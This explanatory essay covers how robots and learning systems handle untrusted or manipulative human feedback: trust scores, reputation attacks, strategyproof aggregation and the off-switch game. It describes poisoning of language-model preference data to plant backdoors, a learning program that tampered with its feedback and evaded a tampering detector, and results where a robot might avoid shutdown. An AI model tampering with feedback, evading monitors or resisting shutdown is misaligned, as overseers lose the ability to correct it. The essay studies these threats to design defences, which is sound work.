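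The belief works less well for people with unusual wishes. Suppose 95% of households store cups upright, and 5% of teachers lie, whichever way their household stores cups. The probability that a teacher is honest and wants cups upside down is 0.95 × 0.05, and the probability that a teacher is lying and wants them upright is 0.05 × 0.95. Both teachers would ask for upside-down cups, and they are equally likely, so the robot is back at 50%. If only 1% of teachers lie, the probability that the request is honest rises to 84%, and repeating the request doesn't raise it further. The result therefore depends on how common liars are, which a designer would have to guess.

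### A verified reward or a trusted teacher

Kessler Faulkner and colleagues cite the theorem about corrupted rewards to explain why REPaIR needs a correct task reward. An engineer can write such a reward for grasping a cup, but to write one for storing Ruth's cups, the engineer must first find out what she wants. Once the reward specifies that, feedback can only help the robot learn faster.

A reward that looks objective can also be wrong. Everitt and colleagues describe a program that learned a boat-racing game by maximising its score. It steered the boat in circles in a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly. The boat lost every race but earned about 20% more points than a winning strategy.

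A trusted teacher is often easier to find than a correct reward, and the robot may need only a few answers from the teacher. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) studies a manager who wants to find the best items in a large collection by asking a crowd to rate them. Some raters are reliable, and the rest may work together to mislead the manager. If fewer than half are reliable, the dishonest raters can copy the honest raters' pattern of scores but apply it to different items. The manager then can't tell from the ratings alone which group is honest, and has to rate some items personally.

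Steinhardt and colleagues developed a method that finds large groups of raters who agree with each other. If 30% of the crowd is reliable, there can be at most three separate groups of that size. The manager rates a few randomly chosen items and keeps the group whose ratings best match the manager's own. Steinhardt and colleagues proved that the manager doesn't have to rate more items as the crowd or the collection grows.

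*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) extended this approach to many other learning problems. Even when most of the data is false, a program can often produce a short list of answers, at least one of which is nearly right. The number of verified examples it needs to choose from the list grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. But the unverified data is useless if the program assumes nothing about it.

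*Semi-verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (2021) later proved that a program can learn a simple kind of yes/no rule even if most of the crowd is adversarial. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) notes that the answers on earlier lists were imprecise, which also limited the final choice, and looks for ways to make the answers more accurate.

There are only two candidate goals for the cups, so a small amount of trusted feedback can make one much more likely than the other. Suppose the robot knows that Ruth's answers are right 90% of the time. One answer makes her preferred position 90% likely, and three independent answers that agree raise the odds to 729 to 1. The robot can then judge other teachers against her answers and even learn from the visitor by reversing his. However, the robot still has to assume that Ruth's feedback is honest. If someone else gained access to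 her account, the robot would judge the other teachers against that person's answers.

### Facts that sensors can check

A robot can check only some of what a teacher tells it. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), which tests whether robots recognise when they lack information, includes a photograph of several cups that does not show which is warm, and another of several snacks that does not show which is the user's favourite. A thermometer could identify the warm cup, but no sensor can identify the user's favourite snack.

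In *Active Perception for Embodied Disambiguation*, Liu and Yang (2026) built this difference into a real robot arm with a camera on its hand. A vision-language model decides whether to move the camera for another look, ask the person a question or select an object. They compared it with three simpler methods on nine scenes with books, boxes and medicines, in 36 trials total.

| Method | Scenes in which the robot found the right object |
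|---|---|
| Look again and ask | 9 of 9 |
| Ask, using one of two questioning strategies, without moving the camera | 7 of 9 with each strategy |
| Choose from the first image | 2 of 9 |

The methods that only asked questions failed when the requested medicine was outside the camera's view. In two other scenes, the person had not said which medicine they wanted. Moving the camera could not reveal that, so the robot had to ask, though reading the labels let it offer the medicines by name. Each method was tried only once in each scene, so the exact scores are uncertain.

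In these trials, what the camera showed never seriously conflicted with what the person said, and Liu and Yang say that their method does not handle such conflicts. They point out that both can be right. If someone says that a box contains stomach tablets but its label is for allergy tablets, the person may have refilled the box. The robot could look again, ask the person to explain, find another way to check or postpone its choice.

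Which of these will help depends on whether the conflict is about a fact or a preference. If the visitor says the cups in the dishwasher are clean but the camera detects coffee in them, another look may settle it. Looking again won't help if the visitor says cups belong upside down and the camera shows them upright on the shelf, because that shows how someone stored them before, not how Ruth wants them stored now. Many statements involve both a fact and a preference. If Ruth wants the cups upside down "because the shelf is dusty", a sensor can confirm that there is dust but not that she minds it.

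Checking facts can also help the robot judge how far to trust the teacher. A visitor who keeps calling dirty cups clean is probably a poor guide to where they go. But it is risky to assume that a visitor who reports facts accurately is a good guide. He could tell the truth about everything the camera can check and lie only about how Ruth wants her cups. If the robot used one trust score for both kinds of statement, his accurate reports would make it more likely to believe the lie.

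### Asking from another room

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a robot learns the reward of a state only while it is in that state, so it has no other evidence to correct a false reward. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a house robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and reports the highest possible reward. What they call decoupled feedback lets the robot also learn about a state from outside it, for instance by asking a person in the kitchen whether it should stand in the shower.

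They illustrate the benefit with two states, each worth either 0 or 1, and at most one place where the feedback is false. Suppose the robot asks about both states from both places, and each time the answer is 0 for the first state and 1 for the second. These answers must be correct, because otherwise the feedback would be false in both places. If the robot could learn about each state only while in it, and got the same answers, the true values could be 0 and 0, 0 and 1, or 1 and 1.

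In general, the robot can learn the true reward of every state if it can ask about each one from a place it knows is reliable. It can also learn these rewards by asking about each state from more than twice as many places as could be unreliable. For example, if at most two places could be unreliable, five are enough, because at least three of the five answers will be correct.

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) uses a related idea to stop a learning program from interfering with its own feedback. At each step, the program chooses one action to perform and independently chooses an action to ask about, and it learns only from the answer. If performing an action raises the score of every possible answer, the program does not learn to prefer that action, because the increase goes to whichever action it asked about.

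They tested this in a simulated apple-collecting game in which the distance between two movable blocks represented the feedback. A standard learning program tampered with the blocks in 78% of episodes. Adding a penalty for detected tampering did not help, because the program learned to evade the detector and tampered in 84%. The better of the two decoupled programs tampered in 6%, the same rate as a program that received the true rewards directly. However, the feedback came from another program that judged actions accurately, so the experiment did not include a dishonest teacher.

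Asking from several places works against a fault that depends on the robot's location, such as a noisy dishwasher that makes it mishear "no" as "yes", but not against the visitor, who gives the same false answer in every room. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that, without further assumptions, a robot cannot distinguish feedback that is true everywhere from feedback that is consistently false everywhere. Asking five people instead would help only if at most two of them gave false answers, which is the reliable-majority condition again.

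## Teachers who exploit the trust score

The liars in earlier sections followed fixed habits. One gave the same false answer in every room, and Hosseini and colleagues' occasional liar flipped answers at random. A strategic teacher instead uses knowledge of the trust rule to choose feedback for its effect on the robot. If the visitor knows that the robot trusts people who have been right before, he can give correct answers until it trusts him and then lie once about something important.

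Designers of reputation systems have studied this problem for more than twenty years. A reputation system collects feedback on people's past behavior and uses it to decide whom to rely on, for example among sellers in an online market. Prost (2026), in *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing*, assumes that attackers know the system's rules. This assumption is sensible for a robot too, since its trust formula may be public. Five tactics from this research would also work on a robot that keeps trust scores.

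| Tactic | What the person does | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Betraying trust (on-off attack) | Gives honest feedback, then lies, sometimes in cycles | The visitor corrects the robot honestly all Saturday and lies on Sunday |
| Lying only where it matters (value imbalance) | Is honest in small matters and dishonest in large ones | He is honest about cups but lies about medicine |
| Returning under a new identity (whitewashing) | Abandons a bad record and starts again | He deletes his guest profile and makes another |
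| Using many identities (Sybil attack) | Poses as several people | He registers four guest profiles |
| Collusion | Agrees with others to support the same false feedback | He and a friend approve each other's corrections |

*A Dynamic Framework of Reputation Systems for an Agent Mediated e-market* (2011) describes value imbalance, in which a seller delivers many cheap items honestly and cheats on a few expensive ones. It also describes sellers who use up their whole reputation just before they leave. A weekend visitor who teaches a robot is in the same position, because a low trust score won't affect him after he leaves on Sunday evening.

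### What one lie costs

Suppose the robot uses the trust formula from Guo and colleagues and adds one full unit of evidence for each correction. After 40 honest corrections, its trust in the visitor is 41/42, or 0.976. If he then tells one harmful lie, his score falls only to 41/43, or 0.953, even if the robot detects the lie, and 41 more honest corrections bring it back to 0.976. If he keeps telling one lie for every 40 honest corrections, his score settles at about 0.976. That score fairly reflects how often he is right, but the robot can't use it to predict when he will lie.

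The robot may never detect the lie, because Guo and colleagues' method judges each correction by a trust-weighted vote, which a trusted liar can win. Suppose Ruth and Daniel both contradict the visitor, and each has a trust of 0.80, from seven units of positive evidence and one of negative. Based on trust, his odds of being right are 41 to 1 and their combined odds are 16 to 1. The blended vote gives his lie a 0.67 probability of being correct. The robot follows him, then adds to his positive evidence and to their negative evidence, which lowers their trust to 0.77 each. Guo and colleagues chose this form of trust partly because it can identify malicious users, but their simulated teachers only made errors at a fixed rate.

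### Trust and stakes

A trust of 0.976 means odds of 41 to 1 that a correction is right. Whether those odds are good enough depends on what the robot stands to gain or lose. If following a true correction brings a benefit B and following a false one does harm H, both compared with ignoring it, the robot should follow the correction only if:

trust × B > (1 − trust) × H

At 41 to 1, H must be less than 41 times B. A misplaced cup easily passes this test. But suppose the visitor says that a bottle of tablets belongs in the low cupboard. If he is right, Ruth won't have to stretch for it, which is worth 1 point. If he is lying, her grandson might open the bottle, which the designer counts as a loss of 1,000 points. The robot should therefore leave the tablets where they are. With no errors on his record, the visitor would need 1,000 honest corrections before the robot moved them on his word.

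Including stakes in the decision improves on a single trust threshold, but it still relies on the odds being right. The figure of 41 to 1 depends on the visitor being as likely to be honest about tablets as he was about cups. That is false if he was honest about cups to build trust he could exploit later.

Suppose one teacher in 20 is a liar who gives honest corrections until a chance to do harm comes up, and the other 19 are always honest. If both kinds are equally likely to mention the tablets, the odds that the correction is honest are 19 to 1, whether the visitor has given 40 honest corrections or 4,000. The real odds are probably worse, because a liar looking for an opportunity is more likely to bring up the tablets.

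### Defences and their cost to honest people

The simplest defence against a teacher who turns dishonest is to forget old evidence. Suppose the robot multiplies both running totals by 0.9 before adding each new correction. After 40 honest corrections, the visitor's trust score is 0.92, and one lie lowers it to 0.83, a much larger drop than before. However, the robot also forgets the lie, and 20 honest corrections bring the score back to 0.91. Forgetting helps Ruth when she changes her mind, but it also caps her trust score at 0.917, or odds of 11 to 1, however long she has been reliable.

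Prost recommends making trust easier to lose than to gain. If each wrong correction counts ten times, one lie lowers the visitor's trust from 0.976 to 0.79. The same rule also penalizes honest mistakes heavily. If Ruth gives 38 correct corrections and makes two slips, her trust is 0.65, compared with 0.93 when slips count once. A harsh penalty also gives people a reason to start again under a new name, because if newcomers begin at 0.5, anyone whose trust has fallen below that gains by creating a new profile. Prost therefore argues that newcomers must start with less trust than people who have damaged theirs, so a carer on her first day would have less influence than someone the robot had already caught lying.

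Keeping a separate trust score for each type of task stops a teacher's good record on cups from raising the robot's trust in them on medicine, but the robot learns more slowly about every teacher. If Ruth's 40 corrections cover ten types of task equally, she has four in each, and her trust score for each is only 0.83. Some of the most dangerous tasks are also rare, so even an honest teacher may never build up a record on them. The liar can still gain trust on medicine by being honest about vitamins, and lie about heart tablets.

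Verifying teachers' identities addresses a different weakness, which is that one person can teach under several profiles. A liar with four profiles can outvote three honest teachers. This is mainly a danger when people teach a robot online, since someone teaching it in person can't easily pose as several people. *Blockchain for Trust and Reputation Management in Cyber-physical Systems* (2021) says that linking accounts to real identities is effective when privacy is not a key requirement. Privacy usually is a key requirement in a home, and a robot that checks faces has to check those of every guest and child.

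The robot can also resist fake profiles by starting with trust in particular people. Prost cites a proof that if a reputation rule treats all identities alike, someone can sometimes gain by creating extra ones. Some rules that measure trust from chosen people prevent this. For example, the robot might start by trusting Ruth and let others gain trust only if she vouches for them. Like the trusted-teacher methods in the previous section, this works only if Ruth is really the one giving the answers.

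Designers can also limit how much influence any one person has. With trust capped at 0.9, the visitor's odds fall from 41:1 to 9:1, so Ruth and Daniel's combined 16:1 would outweigh his lie about the tablets. But if Ruth were right and the two men were mistaken, the cap would let them outweigh her in the same way. The cap also fails if the visitor has two profiles, because two profiles at 9:1 combine to 81:1.

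Asking for confirmation before a high-stakes change is the most promising of these defences against a patient liar, because it doesn't rely on his record. The robot leaves the tablets alone until Ruth has agreed to the move. This takes her time, and she may start approving requests without reading them if there are too many. The robot can use the stakes calculation to ask her only when a mistake would be serious. Asking a second visitor instead would not help if that visitor were colluding with the liar.

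A robot could also test its teachers with questions it already knows the answers to. *Users as Annotators* (2025) does something similar with language models. It shows people answers from two models, one known to be better, and uses their choices to estimate how reliable each person is. A robot could ask a teacher to choose between a carry that spills the coffee and one that doesn't. This would catch careless teachers, but a strategic teacher would pass every test he recognised and lie only when the robot didn't know the answer.

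Prost uses the lowest of several signals, as LUNAA does with its three scores. In a simplified linear model, he proves that this limits what an attacker can gain, provided that no mixture of tricks raises every signal by more than the resources it takes. In his simulations on synthetic data, networks of fake identities and colluding groups lost rank once they grew beyond a small size, but the rankings of honest accounts also matched their quality less closely. The condition in his proof may not hold for Ruth's robot, because being honest about cups might raise every signal at once and take the visitor only a little time.

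### A few false preferences in language models

The evidence that a few well-chosen lies can do real damage comes from language models, which companies often train on people's choices between two answers. Researchers "poison" this data by adding false choices or reversing some of the true ones. *SAFER* (2025) reviews earlier work in which poisoning 0.5% of the data was enough to plant a backdoor, a harmful behaviour that appears only when a particular cue is present. Other attacks manipulated models by reversing a carefully picked 0.3% of the choices.

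Lies this rare would barely affect a trust score. Suppose ten teachers each make 1,000 choices, and one of them supplies all the poisoned data. If 0.5% of all the choices are poisoned, that teacher has lied 50 times. The liar is still right 95% of the time, more often than most of the honest people in the studies described earlier.

The damage can also be hard to notice. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes RankPoison, an attack in which a malicious annotator reversed selected choices so that the model wrote longer answers. The model's behaviour on other prompts did not get much worse, so an ordinary quality test might have missed the change.

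These percentages are not a general threshold. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites a theoretical analysis in which an attacker who can only add false choices may need many of them to mislead the system. Planting one hidden behaviour is also a smaller task than changing a model's behaviour everywhere. It is unknown how the figures would apply to robots. A robot usually learns from far fewer choices, so 0.5% might be a single answer or none.

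### Exaggeration by people who want a different outcome

A teacher can manipulate a robot without wishing it harm. Ruth and Daniel both want a well-run kitchen, but each wants it run their own way. If Ruth realises the robot averages their preferences, she can get more of what she wants by overstating her own.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that applies well to the kitchen. Suppose Ruth cares only about how easy the cups are to reach, and Daniel cares only about how tidy the kitchen looks. The middle shelf scores 1/2 on both. The low shelf scores 3/4 for reach and 0 for tidiness. The robot adds the two people's rewards and picks the shelf with the higher total.

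| | Middle shelf | Low shelf | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are honest | 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 | 3/4 + 0 = 3/4 | Middle |
| Ruth claims to dislike tidiness as much as she likes reach | 0 + 1/2 = 1/2 | 3/4 + 0 = 3/4 | Low |

Ruth raises her reward from 1/2 to 3/4 by pretending to dislike tidiness, while Daniel's falls from 1/2 to 0. She can do this without saying anything outrageous, by picking the messier of two arrangements whenever both are equally easy to reach. Her answers are consistent, and everything she tells the robot about reach is true.

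Kleine Buening and colleagues show that two existing methods for learning from several people can be manipulated in this way. With one of them, a single strategic teacher can make the result almost arbitrarily bad for the group. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes a similar incentive in standard training on pooled choices. This training behaves like a Borda count, a voting system that gives each option points for every rival ranked below it, so voters can help their favourite by ranking its strongest rival last.

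### The price of making honesty the best choice

A method is strategyproof if no teacher can ever do better by misreporting, whatever the other teachers say. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that this guarantee can be very expensive. Their theorem makes four assumptions:

1. Each of k teachers has a reward that is a weighted sum of features the robot knows.
2. Each teacher wants the robot's final behaviour to earn as much of that reward as possible.
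3. The teachers may have any preferences of this kind, and the robot does not pay them.
4. The robot's aim is the highest average reward across all the teachers.

Under these assumptions, every strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average in the worst case, no matter how much feedback it receives.

The proof treats robot learning as an election and applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. If at least three outcomes are possible and the outcome doesn't depend on chance, the only strategyproof voting rule is to let one fixed person decide. Suppose four people share a kitchen and Ruth decides. Her favourite shelf is worth 1 to her and nothing to the others. Another shelf is worth 0.99 to her and 1 to each of them. The robot uses Ruth's favourite, for a total value of 1, although the other shelf would have given 3.99.

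Picking one person at random to decide does not avoid the problem. If there are four people, and each person's favourite is worth 1 to them and nothing to the others, every pick gives a total of 1. A compromise that all four value at 0.99 would give 3.96, but it is never chosen because nobody ranks it first.

This is a worst case, and real disagreements may be milder. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, study rules that settle each decision separately and count only which side a person is on. Under these rules, people gain nothing by exaggerating. Ruth already votes for the low shelf over the middle one, and claiming to hate tidiness adds no weight to her vote. If the robot breaks the tie by choosing each shelf half the time, the average total is 0.875, compared with 1 if it always chooses the middle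 shelf.

The drawback is that the robot no longer learns how much anything matters to people. Two people with a slight preference for the high cupboard would outvote Ruth, who can't reach it. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that choosing the decider at random can lose almost all of the achievable benefit when a few people care strongly and most slightly prefer the opposite. They then tested this method on people's actual choices about kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot answers and trolley problems. The loss was limited in all four cases because none involved such a lopsided conflict.

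Their guarantee for random choice also requires the designer to fix each person's weight before any feedback arrives. A learned trust score conflicts with this requirement. If the robot gives more weight to people who agree with the majority, Ruth can vote with the others on matters she doesn't care about, then use the extra influence on the cups.

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a compromise that estimates each teacher's weights and takes the median for every feature. If three people's weights on height are −1, 1 and 2, the median is 1, and it stays at 1 if the third person claims 200. The method then chooses the behaviour with the best result under a cautious reading of the uncertain estimates. For a fixed set of features, the upper bound on what a teacher can gain by misreporting shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons per teacher, so four times as many comparisons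 halve it. This bound requires each teacher's comparisons to cover the full range of things the robot might do.

The method also requires that the robot can adjust every feature independently. In Ruth's kitchen it can't, because moving the cups to the low shelf improves reach but spoils tidiness. Other researchers accept a weaker guarantee. The method in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025), for example, limits how much anyone can gain from misreporting but does not remove the incentive to do it.

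### Trust weights that reward honesty

Some teachers want influence more than any particular outcome. In *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Hao and Duan (2024) mention weather forecasters who exaggerate the chance of rain to gain more influence over a combined forecast. A badly designed trust score can encourage teachers to exaggerate for the same reason.

*Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) gives an example in which people report a probability and the system later learns the truth, recorded as 1 or 0. A person gets a weight of 1 if the report was within 0.2 of the truth, 0.5 if it was within 0.5, and 0 otherwise. Someone who believes the probability is 0.6 can expect a weight of 0.3 by reporting that belief and 0.6 by reporting 0.8 or more.

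Their own rule removes this incentive by shrinking each person's weight according to the squared error of the report:

new weight = old weight × (1 − step size × (report − truth)²)

Suppose Daniel believes there is a 70% chance that the cups are clean. If he reports 0.7, his expected squared error is 0.21. If he reports 1, it is 0.30, so he would lose more weight by exaggerating. Hao and Duan prove that honest reporting is the best choice under this rule. They also show that methods that score people by agreement, including those based on Dawid and Skene's model, reward siding with the majority.

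The rule works only if the system can check the truth afterwards, so it suits a question about clean cups but not one about where Ruth wants them. It also assumes that teachers care only about their weight, but Ruth would gladly give up some weight to get the low shelf. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) discusses peer prediction, an approach for cases where nobody can check the truth, which pays people according to how their answers relate to other people's. Prost points out that such schemes assume the people are not colluding, and a household is unlikely to pay its guests for advice.

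Nobody seems to have tried any of these strategyproof methods on a robot. Kleine Buening and colleagues offer proofs, and Wojtowicz and colleagues used existing records of human choices. Hao and Duan used synthetic teachers and then trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to recognise whether a radio channel was busy. There also seems to be no test in which people teach a physical robot while trying to game its trust score. The methods would need some adaptation before such a test, because they take comparisons or probabilities as input, while a person standing next to a robot arm may just push it harder.

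## Trust and authority: whose corrections count, and when a robot may refuse

A trust score estimates how likely a person is to be right, not whether that person is entitled to decide. That entitlement depends on whose belongings, home or body the decision affects. A robot therefore needs more than accurate trust scores to determine whom to obey. Giving each teacher a single weight combines reliability and authority, which works only if the most reliable person is also the one in charge.

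### Being right and being entitled to decide

The table shows four people for whom a single weight could go wrong.

| Person | Likely to be right? | Entitled to decide? | What the robot could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel keeps his own mug in the freezer, which nobody else would do | Yes | Yes | Put the mug in the freezer |
| Ruth has become forgetful and asks for tablets that the robot saw her take an hour ago | No | Yes, but her request rests on a false belief | Tell her what it saw and offer to call the pharmacist |
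| A visitor who repairs china says the dishwasher will ruin Ruth's cups | Yes | No | Pass the warning on and let Ruth choose |
| A carer wants Ruth to repeat a balance test that she has refused | Perhaps, about the test's medical value | No, while Ruth can make her own decisions | Leave the test and tell the carer why |

Daniel knows best where he wants his mug, but a robot that scores people by agreement will trust him less if his corrections differ from everyone else's. If a robot gives Ruth's corrections less weight because she forgets her tablets, she also loses influence over where her cups go, although her memory has nothing to do with where she likes them. A robot that recorded trust and authority separately could rely less on what she says about her tablets and still put her cups where she wants them.

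A robot should not always carry out a person's decision at once, even when the person has authority over it. *Robots That Take Initiative* (Patel and Chernova, 2026) gives the example of someone who steps into the road without seeing an oncoming car. The robot should not help this person cross, because its goal is to serve what the person values, and the person would not value being hit. Ruth's second dose is a similar case.

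Separating the two questions also makes the dishonest visitor less of a problem. If he has no say over Ruth's cups, the robot doesn't need to work out whether he is joking, mistaken or sincere. It still has to recognise who is speaking, and somebody has to tell it who has a say over what.

*Who Should I Believe?* (2025), about a family healthcare robot that contradicts a person's memory, cites earlier concerns that a malicious member of a household could use a robot to control or harm another. It also notes that several relatives may share one robot, so each needs an easy way to control it without accidentally changing someone else's settings. Strict access controls may be impractical in a home. Obeying whoever set up the robot would be easy to implement, but it would give an abuser control if they had set it up.

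### How weighting can silence people

Consistency scores can penalise people whose needs vary. Suppose Ruth has arthritis. On bad days she can't lift her arm and wants the cups on the low shelf, and on good days she wants them in the high cupboard, away from her grandson. Of her last ten corrections, six were for the shelf and four for the cupboard. Under LUNAA's consistency rule, the shelf scores 0.2 and the cupboard 0. Since LUNAA uses the lowest of its scores, the robot would reject at least 80% of her requests for the shelf and all of her requests for the cupboard. Daniel always asks for the cupboard, so his requests score 1 for consistency.

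As with the chipped cups, Ruth is following a rule the robot has no feature for. The robot could ask her each morning how her arm feels, which is a small burden compared with losing her say.

People with minority preferences face a different risk. Suppose Ruth wants the low shelf and the three people she lives with want the high cupboard. A method with signed trust could give her a negative α and start reversing her choices. Hosseini and colleagues warn that this reversal is appropriate only when everyone has the same underlying goal.

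The damage could spread to matters on which nobody disagrees with her. Each person has only one α, so if most of Ruth's choices were about shelves, the robot will also read her choices about tea as the opposite of what she wants, even if she is the only one who drinks it. When she picks a lukewarm cup over a scalding one, a robot using an α of −1 and a reward gap of 2 points multiplies the odds that she prefers scalding tea by 7.4.

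A robot could avoid this by learning a separate reward function for each person, so that disagreement would no longer count as evidence of unreliability. Chhan and colleagues' separate votes for groups with different goals are a step in this direction. But the robot still has to put the cups somewhere, and knowing exactly what each of the four people wants does not determine whose preference it should follow.

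### Settling conflicts between users

Patel and Chernova argue that a robot serving several people must learn what each of them values and maintain "some hierarchy of control or ownership". Relatives, carers, doctors and the law may impose further constraints. They place fixed legal and ethical limits at the top of this hierarchy, but describe the choice between a carer's protective rules and the user's wishes as an ethical problem. They raise this as an extension of a theory that otherwise assumes one user, and don't propose a way to build the hierarchy.

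One alternative is to weigh people's reasons instead of the people. Civit, Andriella and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction*, designed a method for a robot that tests how frail older adults are. When a test goes wrong, the carer may want to repeat it and the patient may not, or the other way round. Each reason gets a score between 0 and 1 and can support or attack an option or another reason. For each option, the robot adds up the strengths of the supporting reasons and subtracts those of the attacking ones. The result is E. Both options start at 0.5, and their final strength is:

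- If E is positive: 0.5 + 0.5 × E² / (1 + E²)
- If E is zero or negative: 0.5 − 0.5 × E² / (1 + E²)

In one of their examples, the carer gives two reasons for repeating a test, and the patient gives one against, that she is short of time. Each reason has a score of 0.5. For repeating, E is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5, which gives repeating a strength of 0.6 and not repeating a strength of 0.4. Then the patient loses her balance. This activates a new reason against repeating, the risk of a fall, with a strength of 0.6. E drops to −0.1, the strengths become 0.495 and 0.505, and the robot decides not to repeat the test. Nobody's trust score has changed, and the robot could explain its decision by citing the fall risk.

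The method also handles changing preferences without retraining. In another example, the carer doesn't want to repeat tests because too many patients are waiting. When several patients cancel, the carer lowers that reason's score from 0.9 to 0.6, and the robot's decision changes.

Civit and colleagues calculated what the robot would choose for every combination of reasons on their list, with all scores at 0.5.

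| Who wants to repeat the test | Combinations | Repeat | Don't repeat | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The patient, against the carer's wishes | 128 | 1.6% | 92.2% | 6.2% |
| The carer, against the patient's wishes | 262,144 | 13.4% | 83.2% | 3.4% |

The robot usually sides with whoever wants to stop, mainly because of the fall risk. These percentages count hypothetical combinations, so they don't show how often the robot would do what real patients want. The researchers took the reasons from design sessions with health professionals and patients and from observing tests, but have not yet tried the method in a real conflict.

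The arithmetic is also a flawed way to decide who is in charge, because it gives more influence to people who can list more reasons. In the first example, the carer was ahead because two reasons outweighed one. Yet a patient who can make her own decisions may usually refuse a test without giving any reason. Civit and colleagues mention that designers could give more weight to a carer's health-related reasons, since the carer may know more, but warn that this could systematically favour carers "at the expense of the care recipient's autonomy".

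Another approach lets the robot's user decide in advance how it should respond to other people. *COMMET* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for handling interference while a robot is carrying out its user's task, for instance when someone else gives it a command. The robot can ignore the newcomer, pause to talk, switch to the newcomer's task, or inform its user and wait. The user first looks at 20 scenes of conflicts, chooses a response to each and rates its urgency. A language model then predicts what the user would want in a new situation.

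The system first has to notice the conflict. Its most accurate version was right on 87% of 224 test samples, but on only 77% of those that contained a conflict. The data came from people acting out the robot's point of view. Li and colleagues also built an interface where users can rate the predicted responses, but they report no results from it. Their design makes clear what the robot should do when a visitor interrupts Ruth's task. It is less useful when Ruth and Daniel both own the robot, because each could tell it to ignore the other.

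Current AI models also have difficulty with these conflicts. *LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested several leading vision-language models as the controller of a simulated household robot, with another language model playing the residents. The test included 750 scored episodes, and all the leading models had their lowest success rates on requests that affect several people, especially when they had to reconcile competing requests.

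Even when it is clear who decides, a robot may not follow that person's priorities. *RobotValues* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) showed ten vision-language models AI-generated pictures of household situations and asked them to choose between actions that served different values. By default, the models tended to favour safety and fitting in with people's routines over privacy. When told to prioritise a value that conflicted with these defaults, they chose the wrong action about 80% of the time on average. If Ruth told such a robot that her privacy came first, it might well keep acting on its defaults.

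### When it pays to let a person say no

Some of these robots already disobey. LUNAA, for example, rejects advice it has little trust in. Whether a robot should ever override a person who tries to stop it is a harder question, and Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, turned it into a small mathematical problem. The robot's aim is to do what is best for a person, but it isn't sure what that is. It has three options:

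1. Act immediately, without giving the person a chance to stop it.
2. Announce the action and wait. The person then either lets it go ahead or switches it off.
3. Switch itself off, which is worth 0.

Suppose the robot is about to throw away a box of old papers. With probability 0.6 they are rubbish, and throwing them away is worth 10 points to Ruth. Otherwise they matter to her, and throwing them away loses her 10 points. Acting immediately is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 points on average. If the robot waits and Ruth never makes a mistake, she lets it throw away the papers if they are rubbish and stops it otherwise, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 points on average.

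If Ruth gives the wrong answer with probability e, she stops some useful actions and allows some harmful ones. Waiting is then worth:

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

Waiting is worth more than 2 points only if her error rate, e, is below 0.4. It is worth 5 points if e is 0.1, and 1 point if she answers at random.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never does worse by letting a person who always chooses correctly decide whether it should act, and that it does better whenever it thinks the action could either help or harm. The robot has no reason to disable its off switch, because the person will press the switch only when stopping is better.

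A more confident robot has less reason to wait. If it is 90% sure that the papers are rubbish, acting is worth 8 points and waiting is worth 9 − 10e, so waiting is better only if Ruth's error rate, e, is below 0.1. When the possible gain and loss are equal, as they are here, the robot should wait only if the person makes fewer mistakes than it would by acting alone. An overconfident robot will therefore be hard to correct. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly concludes that when people can make mistakes, the robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain about what they want.

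Higher stakes don't always favour asking. If throwing away the wrong papers loses 100 points and the robot is again 60% sure, acting has an expected value of −34 points and asking has an expected value of 6 − 46e. The robot should then ask only if e is below 0.13. With a less reliable person, it should leave the box alone, because a mistaken "yes" would lose too many points.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also derive a general rule for a robot whose uncertainty about an action's value follows a bell curve:

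benefit of waiting = variance × responsiveness − size of expected value × probability of being overruled

The variance measures how unsure the robot is. Responsiveness is how much more likely the person is to allow the action as its true value rises, and it is 0 for someone who presses the switch at random. The expected value, ignoring its sign, is what the robot would lose on average each time someone overruled it at random. Uncertainty alone is therefore not enough, because the person's decisions also have to depend on whether the action is good.

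The researchers give the extreme case of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear and the toddler can't judge whether it is driving well, so giving the child an off switch would be irresponsible. They add that the same argument would not apply to an adult with a physical disability, who can judge the driving.

However, the game considers only how good a person's decisions are. Suppose the robot is 90% sure that it should throw away Ruth's papers, and she makes mistakes 15% of the time. Throwing them away is worth 8 points on average and asking her first is worth 7.5, so by this calculation the robot should not ask. Most people would object that the papers are hers. The calculation leaves out whatever Ruth would lose by having no say. A designer could include that loss in the points or require the robot to always ask about other people's belongings. Requiring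 it to ask is safer if its estimate of Ruth's reliability might be wrong.

The game also assumes that the robot can learn about the person's wishes only from the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source might disable the switch, find out what it needs to know and then decide. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) relaxes the assumption that the person knows everything the robot knows. If the robot has private information, the best joint strategy sometimes requires it to avoid shutdown, even when the person is perfectly rational. Surprisingly, allowing limited communication can make the robot defer less.

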